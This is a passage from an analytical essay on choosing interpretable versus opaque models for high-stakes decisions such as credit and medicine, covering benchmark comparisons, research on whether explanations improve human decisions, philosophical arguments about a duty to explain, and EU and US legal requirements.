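| Task | Linear model | EBM | Best of the 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious late payment (150,000 borrowers) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Home equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Faulty software modules | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.776 |
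| Accepting a coupon while driving | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

The first dataset is apparently the one Chi and Birbil used for their scorecard. On it, an EBM's AUC is 0.024 higher than a linear model's, and the best opaque model adds only another 0.002. A lender that compares its neural network only with logistic regression would credit the network with an improvement that an interpretable model also delivers. The opaque models have a real advantage in the last two rows.

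The EBM figures come from combining many tuned versions of the model, and the combination is harder to interpret than a single model. With default settings, EBM's AUC on these tasks was at most 0.006 lower.

The largest gaps occur in physical measurements. In predicting the noise from an aircraft wing section, the EBM's typical error was 1.935 decibels, compared with 1.074 for the best model. A likely reason, given in *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), is that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination. The paper describes them as otherwise competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets.

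Since then, *tabular foundation models* have become much stronger. Their developers train them in advance on many other tables. The user supplies past cases with known outcomes along with the new cases, and the model predicts the missing outcomes in one pass, without further training. The best known is Prior Labs' TabPFN, which is trained only on artificial tables. *TabPFN-3* (2026), released in May, handles up to a million rows and, in a single pass, outperforms every other model on TabArena, including tuned and combined models.

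Most other comparisons use XGBoost or similar programs as the rival:

- *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 datasets. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.010 to 0.047.
- *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain in accuracy at 2 to 4 percentage points. It also finds that TabPFN's probabilities match real frequencies better, which matters to a lender that sets prices by risk.
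- *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), from October, has mixed results on medical data. TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on small datasets about diabetes (0.842 to 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 to 0.885). XGBoost won on two collections of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 and by 0.792 to 0.759.

These results suggest that the gap between the best opaque models and the interpretable ones has probably widened, but they don't show by how much, because the comparison is with XGBoost, which is also opaque. On the three credit datasets in the table, XGBoost and the EBM were within about 0.002 of each other. A provider that cites TabPFN's general lead still has to compare TabPFN with an additive model on its own data.

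Benchmark results may also not hold in practice. Erickson and colleagues excluded data that would require training on the past and testing on the future, although lenders use models this way. They also did none of the work on inputs that Rudin considers decisive. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026), an audit for healthcare, concludes that the paper introducing TabPFN's second version made it look better than independent studies do. One of those studies found that the model was of limited use when the available inputs changed after training.

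A provider could partly explain a TabPFN-3 classification by listing the past cases that counted most towards it. The model's last step in classifying a case is to average the outcomes of past cases, giving more weight to those it treats as similar. As with prototype networks, the list wouldn't explain the similarity, which a network with 53 million weights calculates.

Interpretable networks for tabular data have improved too. *XNNTab* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to split a network's activity into features and predicts from those. It was as accurate as XGBoost or slightly less accurate on the datasets tested. However, users have to trust that the features are labeled correctly, which isn't necessary with a scorecard.

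### What reading a model can reveal

Even a real advantage on a test can be misleading. In a well-known case from the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best, with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

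Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, and several colleagues described the case in a 2015 paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the treatment that kept them alive.

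The accuracy test couldn't expose this problem, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. A model that learned the dangerous rule scored better. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the rule too. They might have corrected it for asthma, but they worried that it had learned similar patterns nobody had noticed, so they decided not to use it on patients.

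Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model with some two-input terms to pneumonia data. It was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried, and it represented the effect of asthma as a separate term that an expert could see and then correct or remove.

The Johns Hopkins scorecard has a similarly surprising rule. The original form gives 5 points for a fall in the six months before admission, and the new version gives none. A nurse who sees that can ask whether earlier falls are irrelevant, or whether they score zero because patients were labelled by the care they received. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues note the change but don't settle the question. Reading a model only helps if the reader knows enough about the subject to recognise a strange rule. Doctors recognised the asthma rule as strange because they already knew that asthma is dangerous.

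### Why images, speech and text are different

Rudin's claim about simple models depends on inputs that are individually meaningful, which single pixels are not. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and if a tumour moves slightly to the left, nearly all the relevant numbers change. An additive model with a curve for each pixel would be inaccurate and unreadable. Speech has the same problem, since a recording is a long series of air pressure measurements.

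The meaning of words depends on their order and context. "Approved, not refused" and "refused, not approved" contain the same words, so a model that adds up a score for each word can't tell them apart. To handle such data, a model has to build intermediate concepts, which are the part of a neural network that is hard to interpret.

Rudin expects interpretable designs to succeed here too, and reports that prototype networks have been roughly as accurate as the opaque networks they came from. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, goes further and says that interpretable models can solve even the hardest computer vision benchmarks. More recent results don't fully support that. De Santis and colleagues built concept-based image classifiers that were still less accurate than the opaque originals. INSEAD Knowledge also says that an opaque model may be the only feasible option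 for images, audio, video and generative AI.

A decision based on documents doesn't always need an opaque model at every step. A lender could use a language model to extract figures such as the number of late payments from bank statements, have an employee check them, and use a scorecard to make the decision. Some figures could still be wrong, but an applicant could compare them with the statements. This works only if a short list of facts captures what matters in the documents, which the lender can test as it would any other claim about accuracy.

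### The cost of expert labour

Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take a lot of work. Someone has to decide what makes a model readable in a given field, prepare meaningful inputs and check the result. One doctor she worked with spent months trying to build a scorecard by hand before using RiskSLIM. A TabPFN user, by contrast, can load a table and get predictions almost immediately.

Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle, at least for additive models. In the TabArena tests, an EBM with default settings typically trained in about five seconds per 1,000 rows, and TabPFN's second version in about three. Building an interpretable model mainly requires time from subject experts, but an opaque model may require much of that too. In the fall-risk study, clinical experts sorted 30 prevention measures into routine and intensive ones so that the researchers could label the patients,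 and XGBoost learned from the same labels as the scorecard. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues add that XGBoost needs specialist staff to install and maintain it, whereas nurses can keep using a form they already know.

Rudin answers that for high-stakes decisions, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. That is plausible for society as a whole, but the provider pays the analyst, while a defendant or patient bears most of the harm from a mistake. A provider may therefore save money by skipping work that would be worth doing. Some organisations also have no analyst who could build an interpretable model. The objection is stronger for them, but a lack of staff or money is not evidence that an interpretable model would have been less accurate.

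## Must the choice of an opaque model be justified, or is it enough that it works?

Suppose a provider has made the comparison described in the previous section, and its opaque model is more accurate than any interpretable model it could build. Some philosophers think this is enough, because the people affected get better decisions. Others think the provider still owes those people reasons, or at least an explanation of why it can't give them.

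### The case for judging a model by its results

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London uses these drugs to argue that patients need treatments that work more than they need explanations. Hatherley and colleagues describe his argument in detail, though they disagree with it. On this view, preferring a less accurate model without evidence of a compensating benefit is a "lethal prejudice". The loss of accuracy can be large, as the readable model's extra mistakes on skin images showed.

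Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials showed that this belief was wrong.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend *computational reliabilism*, the view that a doctor can justifiably believe a model's output if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. A good test score alone doesn't make a process reliable in their sense. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, gives the example of a system that predicts criminality from photographs of faces. It might do well on a test, but it would still fail their standard because experts don't consider facial structure a sign of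 criminality.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that transparency would help, because if a second algorithm explains the first, the user needs a reason to trust the second one too. That is a fair objection to post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a scorecard, which a person can read without a second algorithm.

Defenders of opaque models also point out that human decision-makers are opaque. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Hatherley and colleagues accept that such comparisons are a powerful argument against banning opaque models altogether, but add that interpretable models may still have advantages that justify preferring them.

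Durán and Jongsma think reliability can justify a belief but can't by itself justify acting on it. A doctor may have good grounds to believe that a tumour is malignant and still need to ask whether the patient wants treatment.

### What past accuracy leaves open

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas an accuracy test usually measures how well a model matches past records. A model can do well on that test and still be dangerous to use, as in the pneumonia case.

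Developers can test an opaque model against the practice it would change. Buijsman describes a Swedish breast-screening study in which one radiologist and an AI system examined each patient's images independently, instead of the usual two radiologists. Either could refer the patient for further tests. This arrangement saved a lot of work and detected more cancers. A result like that supports using the system, at least in similar clinics, even if no one can explain it.

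Conditions can change after the test. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. Developers often discover such mistakes only when they happen. A lender that predicts default within two years may have to wait two years to see the full results of a bad model. With a scorecard, staff can sometimes anticipate the problem. For example, if banks suddenly raise everyone's card limits, staff know that the points for card use need checking.

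### When accurate advice makes decisions worse

In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision. Its accuracy depends on the model and on how that person responds to it:

joint accuracy = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the model's accuracy, w is the share of its correct outputs that the person wrongly overrides, and c is the share of its errors that the person corrects. The figures below are invented.

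| | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy (a) | 90% | 88% |
| Correct outputs overridden (w) | 5% | 3% |
| Errors corrected (c) | 30% | 50% |
| Joint accuracy | 88.5% | 91.4% |

In this example, the less accurate model leads to better decisions. With the opaque model, the person makes the result worse than the model's output alone.

Real experiments have found similar effects. Buijsman cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI advice. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, which suggests that they had stopped checking. In another experiment, by Yin and colleagues, participants agreed with a model 81% of the time after being told it was 95% accurate, and still 75% of the time after being told it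 was 60% accurate.

These studies are good evidence that a model's accuracy doesn't determine the quality of the final decision. They don't show that an interpretable model would have led to better decisions, because more accurate advice can make people careless even when the model is interpretable. A provider can find out which model leads to better decisions by testing people with each one.

### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

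The broadest evidence comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles. It covers tasks in which people choose between fixed options, such as deciding whether a review is genuine. Haag measures effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual results vary.

| Comparison | Effect on performance |
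|---|---|
| AI with explanations, compared with no AI | 0.52 |
| AI with explanations, compared with AI alone | 0.09 |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 |
| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

An effect of 0.09 is very small. If results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outperform a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time. In the most careful studies, the effect was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the AI's prediction. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that scored the inputs, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

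The effect of explanations varies between tasks, which the average doesn't show. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text, but made little difference when people judged whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations added little useful information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected.

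Combining independent judgements by people and an AI system can work better than giving people AI advice with explanations. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the combination was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to plain advice, while the combination raised accuracy by three percentage points. The combination did worse on deceptive hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time and so had little to contribute.

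Fluent explanations from language models may even do harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations but lower with persuasive ones. This exploratory analysis is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to judge explanations by how convincing people find them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise recommends measuring performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

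Buijsman argues that these disappointing results are weak evidence about the value of real understanding. In several studies, people who saw explanations were no better at predicting what the model would do, so they apparently hadn't understood it. He also cites two studies in which explanations designed to make the AI's answer easier to check reduced overreliance and improved performance. This is a reasonable defence of explanation as a goal, but a provider can't assume that adding one of today's standard methods will make human oversight work.

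Most of the explanations in Haag's studies were post hoc, so the results also don't show whether people decide better with interpretable models. And the studies measured accuracy, but improving it is only one reason for wanting an explanation.

### Reasons that a rejected person can use

A rejected applicant may want to challenge a decision even if the lender is usually right. Buijsman reviews several philosophers who base a duty to explain on such interests. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to represent their own interests when planning how to meet the rules and getting mistakes corrected. Seth Lazar argues that those who use AI to exercise power over others owe them explanations, even if the results are the best possible.

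Some challenges don't require an explanation of the model. An applicant who sees the data can point out that a late payment belongs to someone else. A published breakdown of error rates can support a complaint about the whole system. But an applicant who accepts the facts and thinks the lender drew the wrong conclusion from them needs to know how the lender reached it. Rerunning the model with different facts helps by showing what would change the result, but it doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound.

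The comparison with human opacity is least convincing here. A loan officer may misreport their motives, but the applicant can still ask for reasons, dispute them and have someone else judge them.

Buijsman proposes keeping opaque models away from decisions that people need to contest. One health insurer uses a model to approve claims with high scores. An employee assesses the rest without seeing any AI advice, so a person can explain every rejection. Similarly, an AI system for sepsis can suggest which tests to run, and doctors then make the diagnosis from results they understand.

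This is a practical arrangement, but it doesn't remove the model's influence. Suppose two groups make equally valid claims, and the model sends 10% of one group's claims and 40% of the other's to an employee. If the employee wrongly rejects a tenth of the claims they see, the groups lose 1% and 4% of their valid claims. Each rejection comes with a human explanation, but none covers why the second group's claims were checked four times as often, so the insurer would still have to test the model for discrimination.

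### Does the duty rest on other duties?

In all these arguments, transparency matters because of what it makes possible. This suggests that a duty to avoid opaque models exists only where opacity would prevent someone from meeting another duty. A test case is a hypothetical opaque model that stays accurate in use, treats groups fairly and leaves every applicant able to get a mistake corrected. If nothing is wrong with using it, the duty comes entirely from those other requirements. Lazar would object that its use might still be illegitimate, but that objection also depends on another duty, the duty to exercise power legitimately.

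If the duty rests on other duties in this way, a provider may be able to meet those duties by other means. Maya Krishnan, whose 2020 argument Buijsman summarises, thinks this is often possible. A model's reliability can justify relying on its output, and comparing outcomes across groups can reveal discrimination. To combine the output with their own judgement, people may only need to know which inputs the model considered.

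These replies vary in strength:

| Underlying duty | What a provider can do without explaining the model | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Make accurate decisions | Measure results in use | Predicting failures in new conditions |
| Avoid discrimination | Compare outcomes across groups | Testing groups that nobody recorded |
| Correct individual mistakes | Check the facts and rerun the model | Challenging the reasoning |
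| Keep human oversight effective | Test people and the model together | Helping people spot errors |

Krishnan's suggestion about combining judgements looks weakest, since scores for the inputs have improved people's decisions so little.

A duty that exists to serve other duties can still be strict. A company must keep accounts mainly so that it can pay the right tax and avoid cheating its investors, but without accounts it can't show that it has done either. Similarly, a provider that chooses an opaque model makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it has met some of its other duties. That is a good reason to expect it to explain the choice and provide the missing evidence by other means, even if using the model is acceptable. The amount of evidence should depend on how much the decision can affect people, so a film recommendation needs hardly any.

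### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin has suggested two rules that would turn this expectation into policy. The stronger one would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally good interpretable model exists. The weaker one would allow them but require organisations to report how well interpretable models performed.

Durán and Jongsma describe Rudin as wanting to exclude black boxes from sensitive fields such as medicine. But the stronger rule would still allow an opaque model that had a real advantage, so it largely avoids London's objection about sacrificing accuracy.

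It is hard to decide what counts as equally good. In the late-payment data discussed earlier, the best opaque model's AUC was only 0.002 higher than the additive model's. Under a strict reading of the rule, that difference would be enough to permit the opaque model. A regulator would have to decide how large a difference matters, which depends on how much harm a mistake does. The rule also gives providers a reason not to search very hard for an interpretable model, because one that nobody has built can't be used as evidence against them.

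The reporting rule is easier to justify. It would require the provider to make at least one comparison, and would let buyers and critics decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of readability. For tabular data, fitting an additive model for comparison takes only minutes. But a provider could still exaggerate its opaque model's advantage by comparing it only with a linear model. The report would be useful only if it described which models the provider tried and how much work went into them.

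### Justifying decisions instead of explaining them

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think the debate has wrongly focused on motivating reasons instead of normative ones. A *motivating* reason is what led someone to act, while a *normative* reason is what makes the action right. They imagine a man who gives blood to find out whether he has an infection, because that is less trouble than asking his doctor for a test. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk.

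Some argue that post hoc explanations are meant to give motivating reasons but fail to do so. On this view, people affected by a decision should instead get a justification, meaning an acceptable ethical case for how the system distributes benefits and harms. For example, a patient low in the queue for a kidney would be told about medical need, the chance of a successful transplant and fairness to others. If a model is reliable and justifiable in this sense, people can trust it without an explanation. Humans have to produce the justification, because it requires moral judgement.

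Babic and colleagues' main analogy is an appeal court, where the judge normally examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to discover that judge's real motives. The analogy is imperfect because a trial judge has to state reasons and reach a decision that fits them, whereas with an opaque model someone else writes the reasons after seeing the output. Babic and colleagues also accept that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeal judge, so the real cause of a decision is sometimes relevant.

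In one of their examples, a readable algorithm allocates organs fairly except that it disadvantages anyone who drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't always create trust. But people can object to the rule about cars only because they can read it. If the same rule were hidden in an opaque model, someone comparing outcomes by age or race could easily miss it.

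In the second case, all 50 White patients in a queue of 100 are ahead of all 50 Black patients, although the Black patients are younger and healthier. Babic and colleagues suggest that even this order might be defensible if it came from a random draw. A fair draw would produce it about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so nobody should accept that defence without proof that the draw took place. Appealing to a procedure justifies a decision only if the system followed that procedure.

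Justifiability is more useful for allocating organs, where people can debate what makes a queue fair, than for predicting loan default. When a lender refuses someone, nobody yet knows whether that person would have repaid. The lender can defend its general policy and error rates, but it has little besides the model's reliability to justify the individual prediction.

Justifying a pattern of decisions also doesn't explain why the provider needed an opaque model to produce it. Babic and colleagues themselves favour interpretable models for critical decisions where developers can build them, so their argument supports asking providers to justify both the outcomes and the choice of model.

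### Could compulsory explanations harm consumers?

Economists have raised a different objection, that rules requiring explanations may hurt the customers they are meant to protect. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model two firms that compete on price, quality and explanations. A customer's benefit from a firm's product, apart from a fixed amount, is

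θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d

Here q is quality, θ is how much the customer values it, and p is the price. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The distance d measures how badly the firm's style of explanation suits the customer, and t is the cost of a poor fit.

Partial explanations give customers a reason to prefer one firm over the other, which allows both to charge more. Full explanations suit everyone equally well, so that difference disappears and the firms have to compete on price. Suppose t is £100, the firms use different explanation methods, and quality costs each firm £1 per customer in the market. In the version of the model where explanations matter most to customers, both firms choose the same quality, charge £100 × (1 − ξ) and serve half the customers each:

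| Required level of explanation | Price | Each firm's profit per customer in the market |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | £20 | £9 |
| 98% | £2 | £0 |
| 100% | £0 | −£1 |

In this example, customers would benefit from the low prices at 100% if the firms stayed, but the firms would lose money and leave, so customers would have no product. A regulator could avoid this by requiring 98%. The limit is lower if both firms use the same explanation method, and with these numbers the model then has no stable outcome above 64%.

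The title *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* is more alarming than the paper's results. Mohammadi and colleagues find that compulsory explanations generally leave society at least as well off as optional ones, provided the regulator sets the right level. The published version (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2025) focuses on benefits to consumers and concludes that flexible rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation.

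The 2022 results also depend on strong assumptions: there are only two firms, every customer buys from one of them, explanations cost nothing to produce, customers always prefer more explanation, and explaining a model never makes it less accurate. The last assumption excludes the trade-off between explanation and accuracy that providers of opaque models usually cite. Explanations are also treated only as a product feature that customers enjoy. They don't help anyone correct a mistake or discover discrimination, the main moral reasons for requiring them.

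The model gives reason to doubt that more explanation is always better for customers. It is less relevant to Rudin's weaker proposal, because a lender could report how its model compared with an interpretable one without changing the explanations it gives to applicants.

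## What does the law ask of those who use an opaque model?

Few laws directly address the choice of an opaque model. Legislators, courts and regulators have instead created four narrower duties, and an organisation can meet one while breaching another.

| Duty | Binding law | Guidance, supervisory standards and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a decision | EU data protection law, US credit law, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act | Options for insurance supervisors |
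| Document design choices | AI Act, from December 2027 at the earliest | US banking guidance |
| Give reasons for being unable to explain | EU data protection law, when an organisation turns down a request | None in so many words |
| Avoid models that nobody can explain | French constitutional law, for fully automated decisions by public bodies | Banking standards in the United Arab Emirates, options for insurance supervisors |

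None of the binding rules expressly requires a provider to show that an interpretable model would have been less accurate.

### A refused phone contract

The leading European case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a mobile contract costing €10 a month, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The customer, called CK in the court papers, complained to the Austrian data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The authority ordered the agency to provide this information, and the agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret.

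The case eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) describes the earlier proceedings. The agency had given CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the score came about. It held that the agency had broken the law by failing to provide meaningful information or, at the very least, by failing to give sufficient reasons why it could not.

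That ruling became final, but CK received nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided the agency had already done enough. CK challenged this before Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the agency had to hand over. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value each of her factors received, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

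The information the agency gave CK implied that her credit standing was very good, yet she had lost a €10 contract because of its actual assessment. The Vienna court therefore had good reason to want a check, and it asked the CJEU what the GDPR requires.

### What counts as an explanation

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the automated process works and of its result. The GDPR lets them contest such a decision, and they cannot do that properly without understanding the reasons for it. The ruling deals with several answers that a company might give:

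| What the company offers | How the court treats it |
|---|---|
| A complex formula, such as the algorithm | Not enough |
| A detailed description of every step | Not enough |
| How far different personal data would have changed the result | May be enough for credit profiling |
| "The system is too complex to explain" | Does not remove the duty |
| "The information is a trade secret" | The company must show it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see |

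An adequate explanation has to be concise and intelligible. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how.

It also has to describe the procedure and principles that the company "actually applied". This is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. Equal weighting is a simple and plausible account of a credit score, but it fails this requirement if the agency calculated CK's score another way. The court added that the agency has to explain any such discrepancy that the Vienna court establishes. The judgment doesn't specify how faithful an approximate explanation has to be, so it leaves open whether LIME or Shapley scores would suffice.

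The suggestion about different personal data amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce for any model it can run. The ruling therefore doesn't outlaw opaque models. The lender in the first section could tell its 45-year-old applicant that the network would have accepted them if their card use had been 30% instead of 60%. It is less clear whether one such statement adequately describes "procedure and principles", and the ruling left that judgement to the court in Vienna.

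The ruling treats secrecy more leniently than complexity. If a company pleads secrecy, a court or authority weighs its interests against the applicant's, but complexity does not exempt a company. Austrian law had protected secrets more strongly, generally excluding access to personal data where it would endanger a trade secret. The privacy blog datenschutz-notizen reports that this provision remains on the statute book but that Austrian courts and authorities must no longer apply it.

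The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A credit agency's score can meet this test even though the phone company made the final decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the CJEU ruled on this in 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. A credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A lender whose staff seriously weigh a score against other evidence may still fall outside the rule.

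### Does Article 86 of the AI Act apply yet?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the decision. It covers the systems listed in Annex III, such as tools for credit scoring, recruitment, school admissions and public benefits, except for safety components of critical infrastructure.

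The deployer has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements" of the decision. This is less demanding than explaining how the model computed its output. A bank might comply by telling an applicant that its loan officer relied mainly on a high risk score, and that the main elements of the decision were a late payment and heavy card use. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer group BEUC, asks for more. It argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively, but this is a campaign position, not an official interpretation.

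The Act's timetable changed in 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the change to 27 July, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Articles 11 and 13, for Annex III uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
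| Articles 11 and 13, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | 2 August 2026, at least formally |

The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its own application date did not change. *Article 86*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk that marks amended passages, also shows no change to the article's wording.

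In practice, however, the right probably has no effect until December 2027. It applies only where a high-risk system is involved, and Article 6, the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. A working paper from the Council of the EU, written while the amendment was still a proposal, argued that no system is high-risk as long as Section 1, and therefore Article 6, does not apply.

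Someone seeking an explanation now could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. That argument looks weak because Annex III defines its contents by reference to Article 6. But a working paper doesn't bind judges, so only a court can settle the point.

Many existing models may remain exempt even after 2027. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new rules begin. Read literally, this exempts the deployer as well as the provider. A bank could therefore keep using a credit model from 2026 without ever having to give an Article 86 explanation, as long as nobody significantly redesigns the model. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

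Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. CK would still rely on the GDPR, whose duty to explain a fully automated decision does not depend on the AI Act.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusals. A lender that turns down a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of their right to request them. It cannot simply cite its internal standards or a score that was too low. Unlike the GDPR right, this duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

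The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe factors that it actually considered or scored. The bank in the first section told an applicant that they had too many open credit lines, although closing one would have raised the network's estimate of their risk. That reason would hardly meet the standard, even if it sounded sensible.

Under the commentary, though, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

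Regulation B does not prescribe a method for choosing the principal reasons. Its commentary allows the applicant to be compared either with those who only just qualified or with all applicants. The choice of comparison group can change the result, as it did for Shapley values. The table uses the applicant's points from the scorecard in the first section, on which more points mean more risk. The averages are invented.

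| Input | This applicant | Average of those who just qualified | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 9 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Card use | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Nearly everyone close to the limit has paid late, so compared with them, this applicant stands out more for card use (4 points) than for late payment (1 point). Compared with all applicants, this applicant stands out more for late payment (7.5 points) than for card use (4 points). Both reasons would probably fit into this notice, but with dozens of inputs, the comparison group can determine which reasons the applicant is given.

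In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, stated in a circular that lenders cannot use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons. A circular is only guidance, and the Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty doesn't depend on the circular, because neither the Act nor Regulation B makes an exception for models that are hard to explain.

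### Documenting why the model was chosen

An explanation of a decision doesn't tell anyone why the lender needed that kind of model. The AI Act comes closest to asking for this in its rules on technical documentation. Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare the documentation before release and keep it up to date, and Annex IV lists the contents. In the version that Osborne Clarke reproduces, point 2(b) requires, among other things:

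- the general logic of the system and its algorithms
- the key design choices, with their rationale and the assumptions behind them
- what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its parameters
- any trade-offs in the technical solutions chosen to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems

Those requirements include both transparency and accuracy. On a reasonable reading of the text, a provider that accepted less transparency in return for more accuracy should have to record that trade-off. But Annex IV never mentions interpretable models or requires a comparison with one. A provider might write that it chose a neural network because it performed best in tests, without revealing that it had tested only neural networks.

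The file is for national authorities and, where the Act requires an outside assessment, the independent bodies that carry it out, rather than for the people the system affects. A provider of credit-scoring software normally assesses its own compliance, so outsiders might not read the file unless an authority asks for it. The provider must keep the file available for ten years. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

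Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. An opaque model can meet this requirement, since a bank employee can know that a score means high risk without following the calculation. The instructions must also describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system lacks this capacity apparently has nothing to describe, and Article 13 does not require the provider to say why the capacity is missing.

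In US banking, the corresponding document is only guidance. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it with two other bank regulators, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, good validation includes a documented assessment of a model's design and the main choices behind it. For some models, this can mean evaluating the underlying theory, but the regulators suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others.

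The "or" matters because a bank could benchmark its neural network against an additive model without learning anything about how the network reaches its outputs. The bank would learn whether the network is more accurate, which is useful evidence for choosing it.

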